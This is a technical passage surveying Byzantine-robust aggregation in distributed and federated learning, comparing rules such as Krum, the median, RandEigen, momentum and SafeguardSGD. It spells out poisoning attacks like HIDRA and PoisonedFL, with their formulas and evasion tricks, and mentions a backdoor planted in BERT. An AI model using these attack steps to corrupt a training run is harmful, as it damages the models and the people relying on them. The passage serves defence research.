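The table shows how much each advantage increased the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points. The first two columns compare the strongest attacks by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr when the attacker already had the other advantage. The third compares XFED with the best coordinated attack that didn't know the rule.

| Rule | Seeing honest gradients | Knowing the rule | Coordination |
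|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.5 (43.1 to 43.6) | 13.5 (30.1 to 43.6) | not tested |
| MultiKrum | 1.5 (35.3 to 36.8) | 6.0 (30.8 to 36.8) | 0.5 (21.9 to 22.4) |
| Bulyan | 11.0 (34.6 to 45.6) | 1.1 (44.5 to 45.6) | not tested |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 (45.0 to 45.8) | 4.2 (41.6 to 45.8) | no gain (51.2 to 50.9) |
| Median | 1.8 (39.1 to 40.9) | 1.3 (39.6 to 40.9) | 12 (26.1 to 38.2) |

Most of these differences are too small to interpret. Some attacks on this network did up to 5 points better without the honest gradients, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute to random variation between runs. The 11 points for Bulyan overstate the benefit of seeing the honest gradients, which was at most 4.5 points. An attacker who knew neither the rule nor the honest gradients lowered accuracy under Bulyan by 41.1 points, and one who knew the rule could have used the same attack. The 12 points for the median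 don't measure the effect of communication alone, because they come from PoisonedFL, which also keeps its vectors pointing the same way from step to step. The only clear gain comes from knowing that the server uses Krum.

Knowing the honest workers' gradients helps an attacker little when all workers sample the same data, because the corrupted workers can estimate them. It helps more when the workers' data differ. On FEMNIST, where each worker holds one person's handwriting, it raised the largest loss of accuracy from 8.0 to 30.0 points with Krum and from 19.8 to 30.2 with the median. The increase was greater, from 12.7 to 79.3 points, with a defence that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed, which discards the gradients that stand out most along the direction of greatest variation.

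*Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) assumes by default that the attacker has full knowledge of honest gradients. With shuffled data, this knowledge helps the attacker only slightly, so the assumption overstates the threat only slightly and hiding the gradients is a weak defence. *PoCQ* (2026) relies on hiding some of this information. Its protocol shows each participant only some of the others' updates, so that attackers lack what they need for attacks such as min-max. Keeping the aggregation rule secret would help Krum more than hiding the gradients, but Krum still lost 30 of its 53.5 points to min-sum when the attacker didn't know the rule.

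## Is there a limit that no aggregation rule can beat?

Yes, any rule that uses only the n gradients from a single step has a worst-case squared error of at least f/(n − 2f) times the squared honest noise. Allouah and colleagues prove this using two clusters of numbers. Bareilles and colleagues restate it as a lower bound on the robustness coefficient κ*, the worst-case ratio of squared error to squared honest noise.

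### Two explanations for the same gradients

Suppose 25 workers each send a value for one parameter, and up to five of them may be corrupted. Twenty send 0 and five send 1. The server can explain this in two ways:

1. The five workers that sent 1 are corrupted. All the honest workers sent 0, so the honest average is 0 and there is no honest noise.
2. The five workers that sent 1 are honest but have unusual data, and five of those that sent 0 are corrupted. The honest workers then sent fifteen 0s and five 1s. Their average is 0.25 and their squared noise is 0.1875.

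The server receives the same 25 numbers in both cases, so its output must be the same too. If the first explanation is true, the honest noise is zero, so any output other than 0 is an error that makes κ* infinite. A rule with a finite κ* therefore has to output 0. If the second explanation is true, 0 is 0.25 away from the honest average, and the squared error of 0.0625 is a third of the squared noise. So κ* is at least 1/3 for every rule, and the error can reach 0.58 times the honest noise.

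For other numbers of workers, let n − f of them send 0 and f send 1. Under the second explanation the honest average is f/(n − f) and the squared noise is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the squared error by the squared noise gives

κ* ≥ f/(n − 2f)

The proof also holds when honest workers agree only approximately. If the twenty values were scattered slightly around 0, a rule with a finite κ* would still have to output a value very close to 0, and the ratio would barely change.

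### How much error does the limit allow?

The limit rises steeply with the share of corrupted workers. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) lists it as 0.33 when 20% are corrupted, 0.75 at 30% and 2 at 40%. The square roots of these values give the unavoidable error as a distance, which is 0.58, 0.87 and 1.41 times the noise in the honest gradients.

The limit is a multiple of the noise in honest workers' gradients, so an operator can shrink the error by using larger batches. A cleverer aggregation rule can't do this unless it uses information beyond the current step's gradients, such as each worker's earlier behaviour or a recomputed gradient.

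The limit also rises with the number of corrupted workers a rule is built to tolerate, even if fewer are present. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the same two clusters to show that a rule built for f̂ corrupted workers has a coefficient of at least f̂/(n − f − f̂) when only f are corrupted. With 25 workers, a rule built for five has a coefficient of at least 0.26 when one is corrupted, six times the limit for a rule built for one. Even with no corrupted workers, the rule built for five can be off by half the honest noise, because it has to ignore five honest outliers.

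These limits assume the worst-case honest gradients as well as the worst-case attack. Real gradients seldom form two tight clusters, and the limit is lower for ordinary noise. Suppose there are very many workers, 20% of them corrupted, and the honest values for one parameter follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two such distributions whose means are 0.64σ apart overlap by three-quarters. The attacker can submit values that make up the difference, so that the server receives the same data whichever mean is true. The server's best choice is the midpoint, which has an error of 0.32σ.

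The median achieves this, although its κ* is at least 1.5 with five of 25 workers corrupted. A low κ* therefore protects against unusual honest gradients, but the rule with the lowest κ* isn't necessarily the best for ordinary ones.

### Which rules come close?

With one corrupted worker out of 25, the limit is 1/23, or about 0.043. An example based on a proof by Allouah and colleagues shows that Krum and the median can't come close to it. Twelve honest workers send −1, twelve send 1, and the corrupted worker also sends 1. The honest average is 0 and the squared noise is 1. Krum and the median both output 1, because 13 of the 25 values are 1. Their squared error is therefore 1, so their coefficients are at least 1. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end and outputs about 0.043, for a squared error of about 0.002.

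Allouah and colleagues largely remove this weakness with nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each gradient with its nearest neighbours before applying the rule. In the example, each −1 becomes 0, because its 24 nearest values are twelve −1s and twelve 1s. Each 1 becomes 0.083, which is also the new median.

They prove that if a rule's coefficient is at most κ, mixing gives a coefficient of at most

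8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

The table applies this formula to the best available upper bounds, with m = n − f for MultiKrum.

| Rule | One of 25 corrupted: κ* at least | at most | at most, with mixing | Five of 25 corrupted: κ* at most | at most, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.00 | 6.08 | 2.36 | 7.77 | 17.5 |
| MultiKrum | 0.17 | 1.79 | 0.93 | 4.43 | 10.9 |
| Median | 1.00 | 4.36 | 1.79 | 7.11 | 16.2 |
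| Trimmed mean | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 2.67 | 7.3 |

Allouah and colleagues call mixing optimal, but only in the sense that its bound shrinks in proportion to f/n, as the limit does. Because of the factor of 8, the formula improves Krum's bound only when fewer than about a tenth of the workers are corrupted. It never improves the trimmed mean's bound, which already shrinks in proportion to f/n.

Mixing works much better in experiments than this suggests. Its worst-case accuracy was at least 70% in the tests with unevenly divided MNIST data, and Allouah and colleagues think an average-case analysis would explain the gain. Bucketing, an earlier method that averages gradients in random groups instead of among neighbours, had worst-case accuracies of only 36% to 43% in the same tests.

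Bareilles and colleagues prove that MultiKrum's coefficient is at least four times the universal limit if fewer than a third of the workers are corrupted. In their example, five honest workers send −1, fifteen send 0, and five corrupted workers send a value just below 1. MultiKrum discards the honest −1s because they are slightly further from the 0s than the corrupted values, which it keeps. Its output is about 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25.

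### Errors add up across parameters

A rule that treats each parameter separately can make a small error in every one. When 20% of workers are corrupted, the median's error of 0.32σ per parameter adds up to an error of 0.32σ√d in Euclidean norm over d parameters.

A server that examined whole gradients and had far more workers than parameters could keep the total error down to 0.32σ when the noise is normally distributed. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) points out that the usual coefficient doesn't show this difference because it uses the total noise. The paper's alternative uses v, the variance of the honest workers' gradients in the direction where they vary most.

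Estimators from robust statistics have error bounds in terms of √v that don't grow with d. Researchers call them strong, and call rules such as the median and the trimmed mean weak. Most of the strong ones work as a filter:

1. The server finds the direction in which the gradients vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, the server averages the gradients and stops.
3. Otherwise it removes the workers furthest out in that direction, or gives them less weight, and starts again.

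This works because corrupted workers can't move the average far without adding variance. If a fraction ε of the workers shift their gradients by a distance a in the same direction, the average moves by εa and the variance in that direction rises by ε(1 − ε)a².

In the CIFAR-10 attack by Baruch and colleagues, for example, about 10 of 51 workers shifted every parameter by 1σ. The shift is hard to notice in any one parameter, but across all d parameters it adds a variance of 0.16dσ² in a single direction, where independent honest noise would produce only about 0.02dσ². A filter that examines whole gradients could therefore detect an attack that the median and the trimmed mean let through.

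The difficulty with such estimators is computing time. Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, reduced the time and data they need, but finding the direction of greatest variance normally involves a d × d matrix. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, estimate that this takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. The time grows with d³, so a million parameters would take nearly five years.

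Some strong estimators are even slower. The rule in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) needs no threshold because it checks every group of n − f workers and averages the group with the smallest maximum variance. With 5 of 25 workers corrupted, there are 53,130 groups, and each requires the same d³ calculation.

### HIDRA attacks each block separately

To avoid the cost, practical versions split each gradient into blocks of about 1,000 parameters and filter each block on its own. Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack on this shortcut, called HIDRA. In every block, the corrupted workers all send the honest average moved by a distance z towards zero, and past it if z is long enough. The attacker chooses z so that the variance just stays within the filter's threshold ξ:

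z = √( (ξ − v) / (ε² + ε(1 − ε)²) )

Here v is the largest honest variance within the block. The attacked implementations set ξ to √20 (about 4.5) times an estimate of v. If that estimate is right and 20% of the workers are corrupted, z is 4.5√v. The filter then removes no workers, and the average moves by 0.91√v.

Within one block, the error matches the theoretical guarantee up to a constant factor. But the attacker repeats the attack in every block, and equal errors in c blocks combine into a total error √c times as large as each one. The MNIST network had 320,000 parameters, so its 320 blocks multiplied the error by 18, and the CIFAR-10 network's 1,700 blocks multiplied it by 41. The errors that Choudhary and colleagues measured during training almost exactly matched their formula.

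The 2023 tests of HIDRA used 100 workers, 20 of them corrupted, and shuffled data. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing. No-Regret is a second filter that adjusts the workers' weights differently. The table shows the accuracy each model lost, in percentage points.

| Defence and attacker's knowledge | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, all gradients | 87 | 70 | 62 |
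| Filter, own workers' gradients | 86 | 65 | 26 |
| No-Regret, all gradients | 87 | 70 | not tested |

HIDRA lowered accuracy on MNIST from 94% to 7%. Earlier attacks lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points against the same defences. With only 5% of workers corrupted, HIDRA still lowered accuracy by 74 points on Fashion-MNIST, and with 10% corrupted, it lowered accuracy by more than 20 points on CIFAR-10.

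Part of the damage may come from the filters' threshold, which was the same for every block and so gave the attacker extra room in blocks where honest gradients varied little. Choudhary and colleagues reply that HIDRA can adapt to a separate threshold for each block, because any threshold has to allow for that block's normal variance, but they didn't test this. They also say that HIDRA isn't stealthy and that a specialised defence could detect it.

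Their claim that the computing bottleneck is fundamental is less convincing. They prove that, for certain inputs, a fast strong estimator would also give a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance. But they acknowledge that approximate methods can find this direction in about n²d operations, which is practical when there are few workers.

An exact method needs a similar amount of computation. The server subtracts the average from every gradient, then computes the inner product of each pair. This n × n table has the same non-zero eigenvalues (the variances in the main directions) as the d × d table, and it also gives each worker's position along the direction of greatest variance. For 100 workers this takes about 5,000 inner products, roughly as much computation as Krum. When there are far fewer workers than parameters, the server can therefore filter whole gradients without splitting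 them into the blocks that HIDRA exploits.

### A filter in near-linear time

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, avoid blocks with a different shortcut. Their method, RandEigen, has a running time that grows almost in proportion to nd:

1. The server multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which compresses it while roughly preserving the distances between gradients. For a network with 262,000 parameters, about 1,250 numbers per worker remain.
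2. It estimates the direction of greatest variance by repeated multiplication, a method called power iteration.
3. It removes each worker with a probability proportional to its distance from the average in that direction. The furthest worker always goes.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the largest variance stops changing, 2f rounds have passed, or no more than n − 5f workers remain.
5. It averages the original gradients of the remaining workers.

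The server doesn't need a threshold based on clean gradients, which an operator may not have. HIDRA also can't work as designed, because it places its vectors just inside a known threshold.

Lee and colleagues tested RandEigen with 20% of workers corrupted. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters, to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. The table shows accuracy under HIDRA.

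| Model | No attack, plain average | HIDRA, plain average | HIDRA, filter in blocks | HIDRA, RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 94.5% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST network | 81.1% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| BERT | 94.5% | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

RandEigen also reduced the success rate of a backdoor in BERT from 100% to 6.6%, but the filter in blocks did nearly as well, with 9.1%. RandEigen's clear advantage is against HIDRA. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy by up to 2 points, because it always removes some honest workers. It kept working with up to a third of the workers corrupted.

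On the image networks, RandEigen took 2 to 3 seconds per step, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for the block filters and less than 0.01 seconds for plain averaging. The BERT timings are less reliable because, under HIDRA, each block filter's time for BERT matches its time for the MNIST network to two decimal places, although BERT is about 500 times larger and had 20 workers instead of 100.

RandEigen isn't the first strong estimator with a near-linear running time, although Lee and colleagues claim it is. Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge (2018), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, presented an earlier one whose running time rises steeply as the corrupted share falls. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, removed that dependence. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust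 Statistics* (2019) describes both lines of work. RandEigen adds a method that others can readily use in training, and *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) already uses it.

### What RandEigen leaves open

The tests don't include an attack designed against RandEigen's own stopping rule, so RandEigen's success against HIDRA shows only that it resists an attack aimed at other defences. Lee and colleagues also place attacks that barely bias each step outside the method's scope, and these may well include the small persistent shifts of Baruch and colleagues.

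The proof covers corrupted shares of up to 1/12, or two workers out of 25, and the error bound holds only on average over the method's random choices. The main tests use a 20% share, which is above that limit and also makes one safeguard useless. The filter is meant to stop once only n − 5f workers remain, but at 20% that number is zero, so the rule doesn't prevent the filter from removing every worker.

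The bound itself is loose. It limits the error to

√20 · (2/ε + 2) · √v

which is 116√v when a twelfth of the workers are corrupted and 903√v when 1% are. The bound gets worse as the number of corrupted workers falls, although the attacker gets weaker. By comparison, the two-cluster limit at a twelfth is 0.32√v.

Having few workers also removes most of the benefit of a bound in terms of v. The differences among m honest gradients span at most m − 1 directions, so the noisiest direction contains at least 1/(m − 1) of the total variance. With 20 honest workers, √v is at least 23% of the total noise, however many parameters there are, so replacing the total noise with √v improves a bound by at most a factor of 4.4 rather than √d.

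When a twelfth of the workers are corrupted, the trimmed mean's error is at most 0.81 times the total noise, a tighter guarantee than RandEigen's in any run with fewer than about 20,000 workers. RandEigen may still do better in practice, as it did against HIDRA, but its proof doesn't guarantee that.

An attacker can shift the average even when the filter examines whole gradients. If 20 of 100 workers are corrupted, the honest noise is independent, and the server uses the √20 threshold without blocks, the attacker can move the average by about 0.1σ in every parameter. The shift is roughly as large as the noise left in the average of 80 honest gradients, but the attacker can keep it in the same direction at every step.

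## Does tracking workers over many steps expose a small persistent bias?

Tracking workers over many steps exposes a small persistent bias if the same workers stay corrupted and all workers sample the same data. A bias too small to notice in one step adds up in proportion to the number of steps T, while independent noise grows only as √T.

Suppose a corrupted worker shifts one parameter's gradient by 0.1σ at every step, where σ is the standard deviation of the honest noise. After 2,500 steps, the shifts add up to 250σ. An honest worker's summed noise has a standard deviation of about √2,500 × σ, or 50σ, so the corrupted worker's shifts total five standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a deviation that large less than once in a million times.

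| Shift per step | Steps to reach one standard deviation | Steps to reach five |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 1 | 25 |
| 0.3σ | 11 | 278 |
| 0.1σ | 100 | 2,500 |
| 0.01σ | 10,000 | 250,000 |

A smaller shift also has a larger total effect before the server can detect it. If 20% of workers are corrupted and the server averages all the gradients, a shift of 1σ adds up to 5σ in the average over 25 steps, while a shift of 0.1σ adds up to 50σ over 2,500 steps. Where the loss is nearly flat, most of this accumulated shift remains.

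Tracking limits the attacker. If a fifth of the workers are corrupted and each must keep its accumulated deviation below five standard deviations, or 5σ√T after T steps, together they can shift the average by at most 0.2 × 5σ√T = σ√T. With 25 workers, ordinary noise in the average adds up to σ√T/5, so the attacker's shift is at most five times the noise however long the run lasts, whereas without tracking that ratio keeps growing.

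### Why the server needs to know who sent what

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that rules that use only the current step's gradients can fail to reach the best parameters even after unlimited training. Their theorem covers Krum, Bulyan, the median, the trimmed mean and every other method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the workers' names at each step.

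An example shows why names matter. A server has 100 workers, up to 20 of them corrupted, and at each step it receives about ninety 0s and ten 1s. It can explain this in two ways:

1. All the workers are honest, and each has a 10% chance of sending 1. The true gradient is 0.1.
2. The honest workers always send 0, and the corrupted ones send all the 1s, varying their number to imitate chance. The true gradient is 0.

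A server looking at typical steps can tell these cases apart only if it tracks which worker sent each value. If the 1s come from the attacker, at least 80 workers never send one, whereas an honest worker with a 10% chance of sending 1 at each step would go 100 steps without doing so only about once in 38,000 times.

For a loss with curvature μ and a corrupted share δ, the theorem puts the unavoidable excess loss at the order of δσ²/μ, where σ² is the total variance of one worker's gradient, so the damage is greater when the loss is flatter. The theorem requires at least 4(1 + log T) corrupted workers for a run of T steps, which is about 35 for 2,500 steps. It therefore doesn't strictly apply to the experiments with 25 or 50 workers, although the attacks succeeded there too. The example suggests a reason for the requirement. With 100 workers, chance alone would produce more than twenty 1s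 about once in 1,200 steps, which would rule out the attack. Such steps become rarer as the number of workers grows.

### Momentum at the workers

The remedy Karimireddy and colleagues propose is for each worker to send a running average of its gradients, called its momentum:

new mᵢ = (1 − β) · gᵢ + β · old mᵢ

Here gᵢ is the worker's latest gradient, and β is between 0 and 1. Averaging multiplies the variance of independent noise by (1 − β)/(1 + β) but leaves a constant bias unchanged.

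| β | Gradients averaged, roughly | Remaining noise | A 0.1σ bias as a multiple of that noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | σ | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.23σ | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.07σ | 1.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.02σ | 4.5 |

Momentum narrows the range in which corrupted workers can shift their gradients without being detected, but it doesn't identify those workers. In the earlier one-parameter model with a flat loss, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations left the loss 1.04 above its minimum. With β = 0.9, the same 0.36 standard deviations is a much smaller distance, and the excess loss falls to 0.055. With β = 0.99 it is 0.005, so a fixed β reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it.

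When the server aggregates with Krum or the median, the workers have to apply momentum themselves, because momentum applied at the server only averages outputs that the attacker has already biased. With plain averaging, the result is the same whether the workers or the server apply momentum.

Momentum also helps meet the noise conditions that El-Mhamdi and colleagues had found were almost always violated, often because the ratio of squared noise to squared gradient was 10 to 100 times too large. At best, momentum can reduce that ratio 19-fold with β = 0.9 and about 200-fold with β = 0.99. These reductions require the true gradient to stay nearly constant over the steps being averaged. If it changes direction, the older gradients partly cancel the newer ones.

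In *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault tested worker momentum in 736 configurations covering two attacks and six defences, with five runs of each. Momentum raised the best accuracy in every case where an attack had cut it by at least 20%, and recovered at least 20% in more than 60% of those cases.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum combined with a suitable aggregation rule brings the average squared gradient down to the order of

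√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) )

Adding workers doesn't shrink the attacker's term, δ, but the whole expression shrinks as training continues. With five of 25 workers corrupted, the sum in the second bracket is 0.24, compared with 0.04 when none are, so training takes about six times as many steps to reach the same bound, ignoring constants. The proof also needs β to be closer to 1 in longer runs, with 1 − β proportional to 1/√T. Experiments usually fix β at a value such as 0.9 or 0.99, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to them.

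### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues also introduced an aggregation rule, centred clipping, that limits how far each worker can pull the result. The server starts from the previous step's aggregate, v, and computes

new v = v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

The server treats any worker's value further than the radius τ from v as if it were exactly τ away. In the earlier seven-worker example, six honest workers send values from 1.5 to 2.4 and the corrupted one sends −26. If v is 2 and τ is 0.5, the server treats −26 as 1.5, and the new aggregate is 1.93. The corrupted worker can never shift the aggregate by more than τ/n, which is 0.07 here. The computation grows in proportion to nd, as it does for the median.

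Centred clipping doesn't discard unusual honest gradients. In a test on MNIST with no attacker, each digit class was half as common as the one before, and 16 workers each computed gradients on one image at a time. Krum, the median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients) learned only the two most common classes, which limited their accuracy to 75%. Centred clipping did not have this limit.

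The rule uses the previous aggregate but keeps no record of individual workers, so the theorem about shuffled names still applies to it. In a test that trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with five of 25 workers corrupted, the rule lost significant accuracy under the attack by Baruch and colleagues when used without momentum, as the other robust rules did. Adding momentum brought its accuracy very close to that of training without an attacker.

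The proof is weaker than this result because it covers at most 10% corrupted workers, or two out of 25, and its error bound contains a factor of 4,000. In a test of the clipping radius, accuracy was stable for radii from 0.1 to 1,000. But at 1,000 the server probably clips almost nothing and simply averages, so the test is weak evidence that clipping protected against the attack.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, object that centred clipping needs prior knowledge of the noise and a good first guess at the honest average. They proved convergence for other rules instead, with any corrupted share below one half. A rule F qualifies if, for every group S of n − f workers,

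‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖ ≤ λ · (largest distance between any two vectors in S)

The two clusters used to prove the single-step limit also show that λ is at least f/(n − f), which is 0.25 when five of 25 workers are Byzantine. For large models, the bounds on λ are 2.0 for the geometric median, 2.2 for the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum, and 5.6 for the median. Averaging the n − f vectors that lie closest together reaches 0.5, but the server may have to check every possible group to find them.

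Even a rule with a high λ can converge, because honest workers' momentums draw closer together as training proceeds. This shrinks the distance that λ multiplies, which reduces how far an attacker can shift the aggregate. The proof is difficult because momentum includes old gradients, which makes it a biased estimate of the true gradient at the current step. Farhadkhani and colleagues tested four attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Robust aggregation and momentum worked best together, and each performed poorly against some attacks when used alone.

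### A running total for each worker

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* takes a more direct approach, with a filter called SafeguardSGD that removes suspicious workers:

1. The server keeps a running total of each worker's gradients over a fixed window of steps.
2. It finds a worker whose total is within a threshold distance of more than half of the others, and uses that total as a reference.
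3. It drops every worker whose total is more than twice the threshold from the reference.
4. It averages the current gradients of the remaining workers.

The threshold grows with the square root of the window's length, as the accumulated noise in honest workers' gradients does. In the experiments, the server used two windows, one lasting a single pass through the data and the other six passes. Ten workers, four of them corrupted, trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy using only honest gradients was 91.7%.

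The table shows accuracy under two attacks. The first is the attack by Baruch and colleagues with a shift of 0.3σ. The second is designed against the filter, and in it corrupted workers send the gradient reversed and scaled to 0.6 of its length. Zeno is a defence that judges gradients using a small sample of data.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, small shift | CIFAR-10, attack on filter | CIFAR-100, small shift | CIFAR-100, attack on filter |
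|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeguardSGD | 91.8% | 89.3% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| Median | 21.4% | 21.4% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Geometric median | 22.0% | 23.1% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| Krum, three corrupted | 22.4% | 28.7% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Zeno | 33.4% | 74.5% | 10.9% | 5.0% |

The filter caught all four corrupted workers under the small shift. In a run where one of them behaved honestly for the first half-pass through the data, that worker's distance from the reference grew in proportion to √T at first and then to T, so the server soon caught it.

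The attack designed against the filter avoided detection but did limited damage on CIFAR-10. When four of ten workers send −0.6 times the gradient, the average keeps its direction but shrinks to 36% of its length, which is much like training at a lower learning rate. When the corrupted workers increased the factor to 0.7, the filter began to catch some of them, and accuracy returned to 92%. The attack did more damage on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points.

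A finite window also lets a small enough bias go undetected indefinitely. The totals restart with each window, so a shift just under 0.1σ per step stays below five standard deviations of the total over 2,500 steps, and the attacker can repeat it in every window. Longer windows lower the largest shift that can go undetected, and in the theory the windows lengthen as the learning rate falls.

The thresholds in the proof are too loose to use. For ten workers, 2,500 steps and a 1% chance of error, the one-window version drops a worker only when its total deviation reaches about 3,200 times the largest possible honest deviation in one step. A worker that deviated by that maximum at every step would reach only about 2,500 times that amount, so it would never be dropped. The experiments used tighter thresholds set by an automated procedure, which requires a trial run on a worker known to be honest.

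Karimireddy and colleagues criticise the filter's assumption that noise from honest workers never exceeds a fixed limit, which even normally distributed noise violates. A footnote to the proof relaxes this to allow noise with rapidly thinning tails, but that is still a stronger assumption than the momentum proofs make, since they require only finite variance.

### Subtracting noise before sending

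Variance reduction removes noise by comparing each gradient with an earlier one on the same data. Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks*, have every worker store the latest gradient it computed for each of its examples. When it draws an example, it sends

new gradient − stored gradient for that example + average of all stored gradients

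As the model converges, the first two terms become almost equal, so the random choice of example has little effect. The server combines the results with the geometric median. When 20% of workers are corrupted and all workers have the same data, the median's mean squared error is at most 7.1 times the variance of the honest messages, so reducing that variance lowers the bound.

Storing a gradient for every example is impractical for large models. A gradient with 100 million parameters takes 400 megabytes at four bytes each, so a worker with 10,000 examples would need 4 terabytes. If training uses each example only once, there is also no earlier gradient to subtract.

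Karimireddy and colleagues avoid the storage by adding a small correction to momentum that compensates for its lag. With this correction, training 100 times longer reduces their bound on the squared gradient about 22-fold, compared with 10-fold for ordinary momentum. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* adds a second running average, which roughly halves the variance again. For plain running averages, though, doubling the length of a single average would reduce the variance by the same amount, with the same average delay as using two.

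### Attacks aimed at centred clipping

Özfatura and colleagues first showed that the attack by Baruch and colleagues works because its shifts accumulate over many steps. When they reversed the sign of the shift at every step, training with the trimmed mean converged normally. In the original attack, successive shifts point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 (1 means exactly the same direction). The direction comes from the spread of honest gradients, which changes slowly. Worker momentum reduces the size of the shift but helps the attacker keep its direction, raising the similarity to 0.995 at β = 0.9 and 0.999 at β = 0.99.

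Their own attack works because centred clipping checks how far a vector is from the previous aggregate but not in which direction. An attacker can work out the previous aggregate from the change in the shared parameters and the learning rate. The corrupted workers start from that point and add a vector at right angles to the current direction of training. They derive the added vector from the same fixed vector at every step, so these vectors point in similar directions over time. The resulting aggregate also becomes the centre for the next step's clipping.

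Suppose five of 25 workers are corrupted and the clipping radius τ is smaller than the honest noise. Each corrupted worker pulls the aggregate by the full τ/n in the same direction. The honest workers pull it back, but the server clips them too, and most of their clipped length is random noise. By a rough calculation, these pulls balance when the aggregate is about 0.26 times the honest noise away from the honest average. With plain averaging, the same corrupted workers would move it by 0.2 times the noise if each shifted its gradient by one standard deviation.

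Checking for unusual directions instead of distances wouldn't help, because the server would flag the honest workers. With β = 0.9 and a radius of 0.1, the corrupted update had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the previous aggregate, while the honest average had 0.2.

The attack lowered accuracy by up to 33% and also worked against the trimmed mean and the geometric median. It undermines the claim that centred clipping gives near-complete protection, but it doesn't contradict the momentum theorems, because the distance it can gain is still proportional to the honest workers' noise, which a higher β reduces. A filter that keeps a total for each worker should also detect the attack, because its direction is steady. Özfatura and colleagues propose instead that the server clip the workers in successive groups and move the centre after each group, so that the attacker can't predict the centre's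 position. They report that this withstands their attack.

### One direction for the whole run

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) introduces PoisonedFL, an attack that relies entirely on its effects adding up over many steps. Xie, Fang and Gong also measured how often the attack by Fang and colleagues reverses its own earlier push. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, that attack reversed its push on only about 10% of parameters per step during roughly the first 1,000 steps, and the model's error was high. Later it reversed its push on more than 40% of parameters per step, and the model recovered.

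In PoisonedFL, the attacker randomly chooses at the start whether to push each parameter up or down, and never changes the choice. Moving a model far enough in almost any random direction ruins it, so the attacker doesn't need to know which direction is harmful. The attacker uses the last change in the shared model to estimate how large a typical honest update is in each parameter, and scales its own updates to match.

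The attacker also tests whether the attack is affecting the model. It counts the parameters that moved in the direction it pushed them over the last 50 steps. If the server is filtering out the corrupted updates, about half should match by chance. In a model with 100,000 parameters, a match of 50.4% is enough to show an effect at the 1% level. If the match is too low to be significant, the attacker reduces the size of its updates by 30%.

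Xie, Fang and Gong tested the attack on five datasets, against plain averaging and eight defences. They added 240 fake participants to 1,200 honest ones, and the server selected a tenth of them in each round. The attack raised the error rate by 16 to 91 percentage points, and in 29 of the 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation method, the model did about as badly as random guessing or worse.

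One of the defences, FLDetector, tracks participants over time, but it looks for inconsistent updates, assuming that fabricated updates won't follow a worker's data. PoisonedFL's updates are consistent, so FLDetector doesn't flag them. Another defence, designed for this attack, looked for participants whose updates kept the same signs. The attacker evaded it by randomly flipping a small share of the signs in each round, which weakened the attack only slightly.

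Randomly flipping some signs wouldn't hide the attack from a defence that keeps a running total of each worker's gradients. If 10% of the signs flip, the average push in each parameter is still 80% of its former size, so the total push grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. The eight main defences tested don't include worker momentum or SafeguardSGD, so the results don show that the attack defeats either one when workers share the same data. Tracking workers is harder in federated learning, because participants have different data and take part only occasionally.

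### Guarantees under weaker assumptions

Most of these proofs assume that the gradient can't change faster than a fixed rate as the parameters move. Neural networks often violate this, because the gradient tends to change faster where it is large. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, allow for this by letting the permitted rate grow with the gradient's length:

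‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ (L₀ + L₁ · largest gradient length between x and y) · ‖x − y‖

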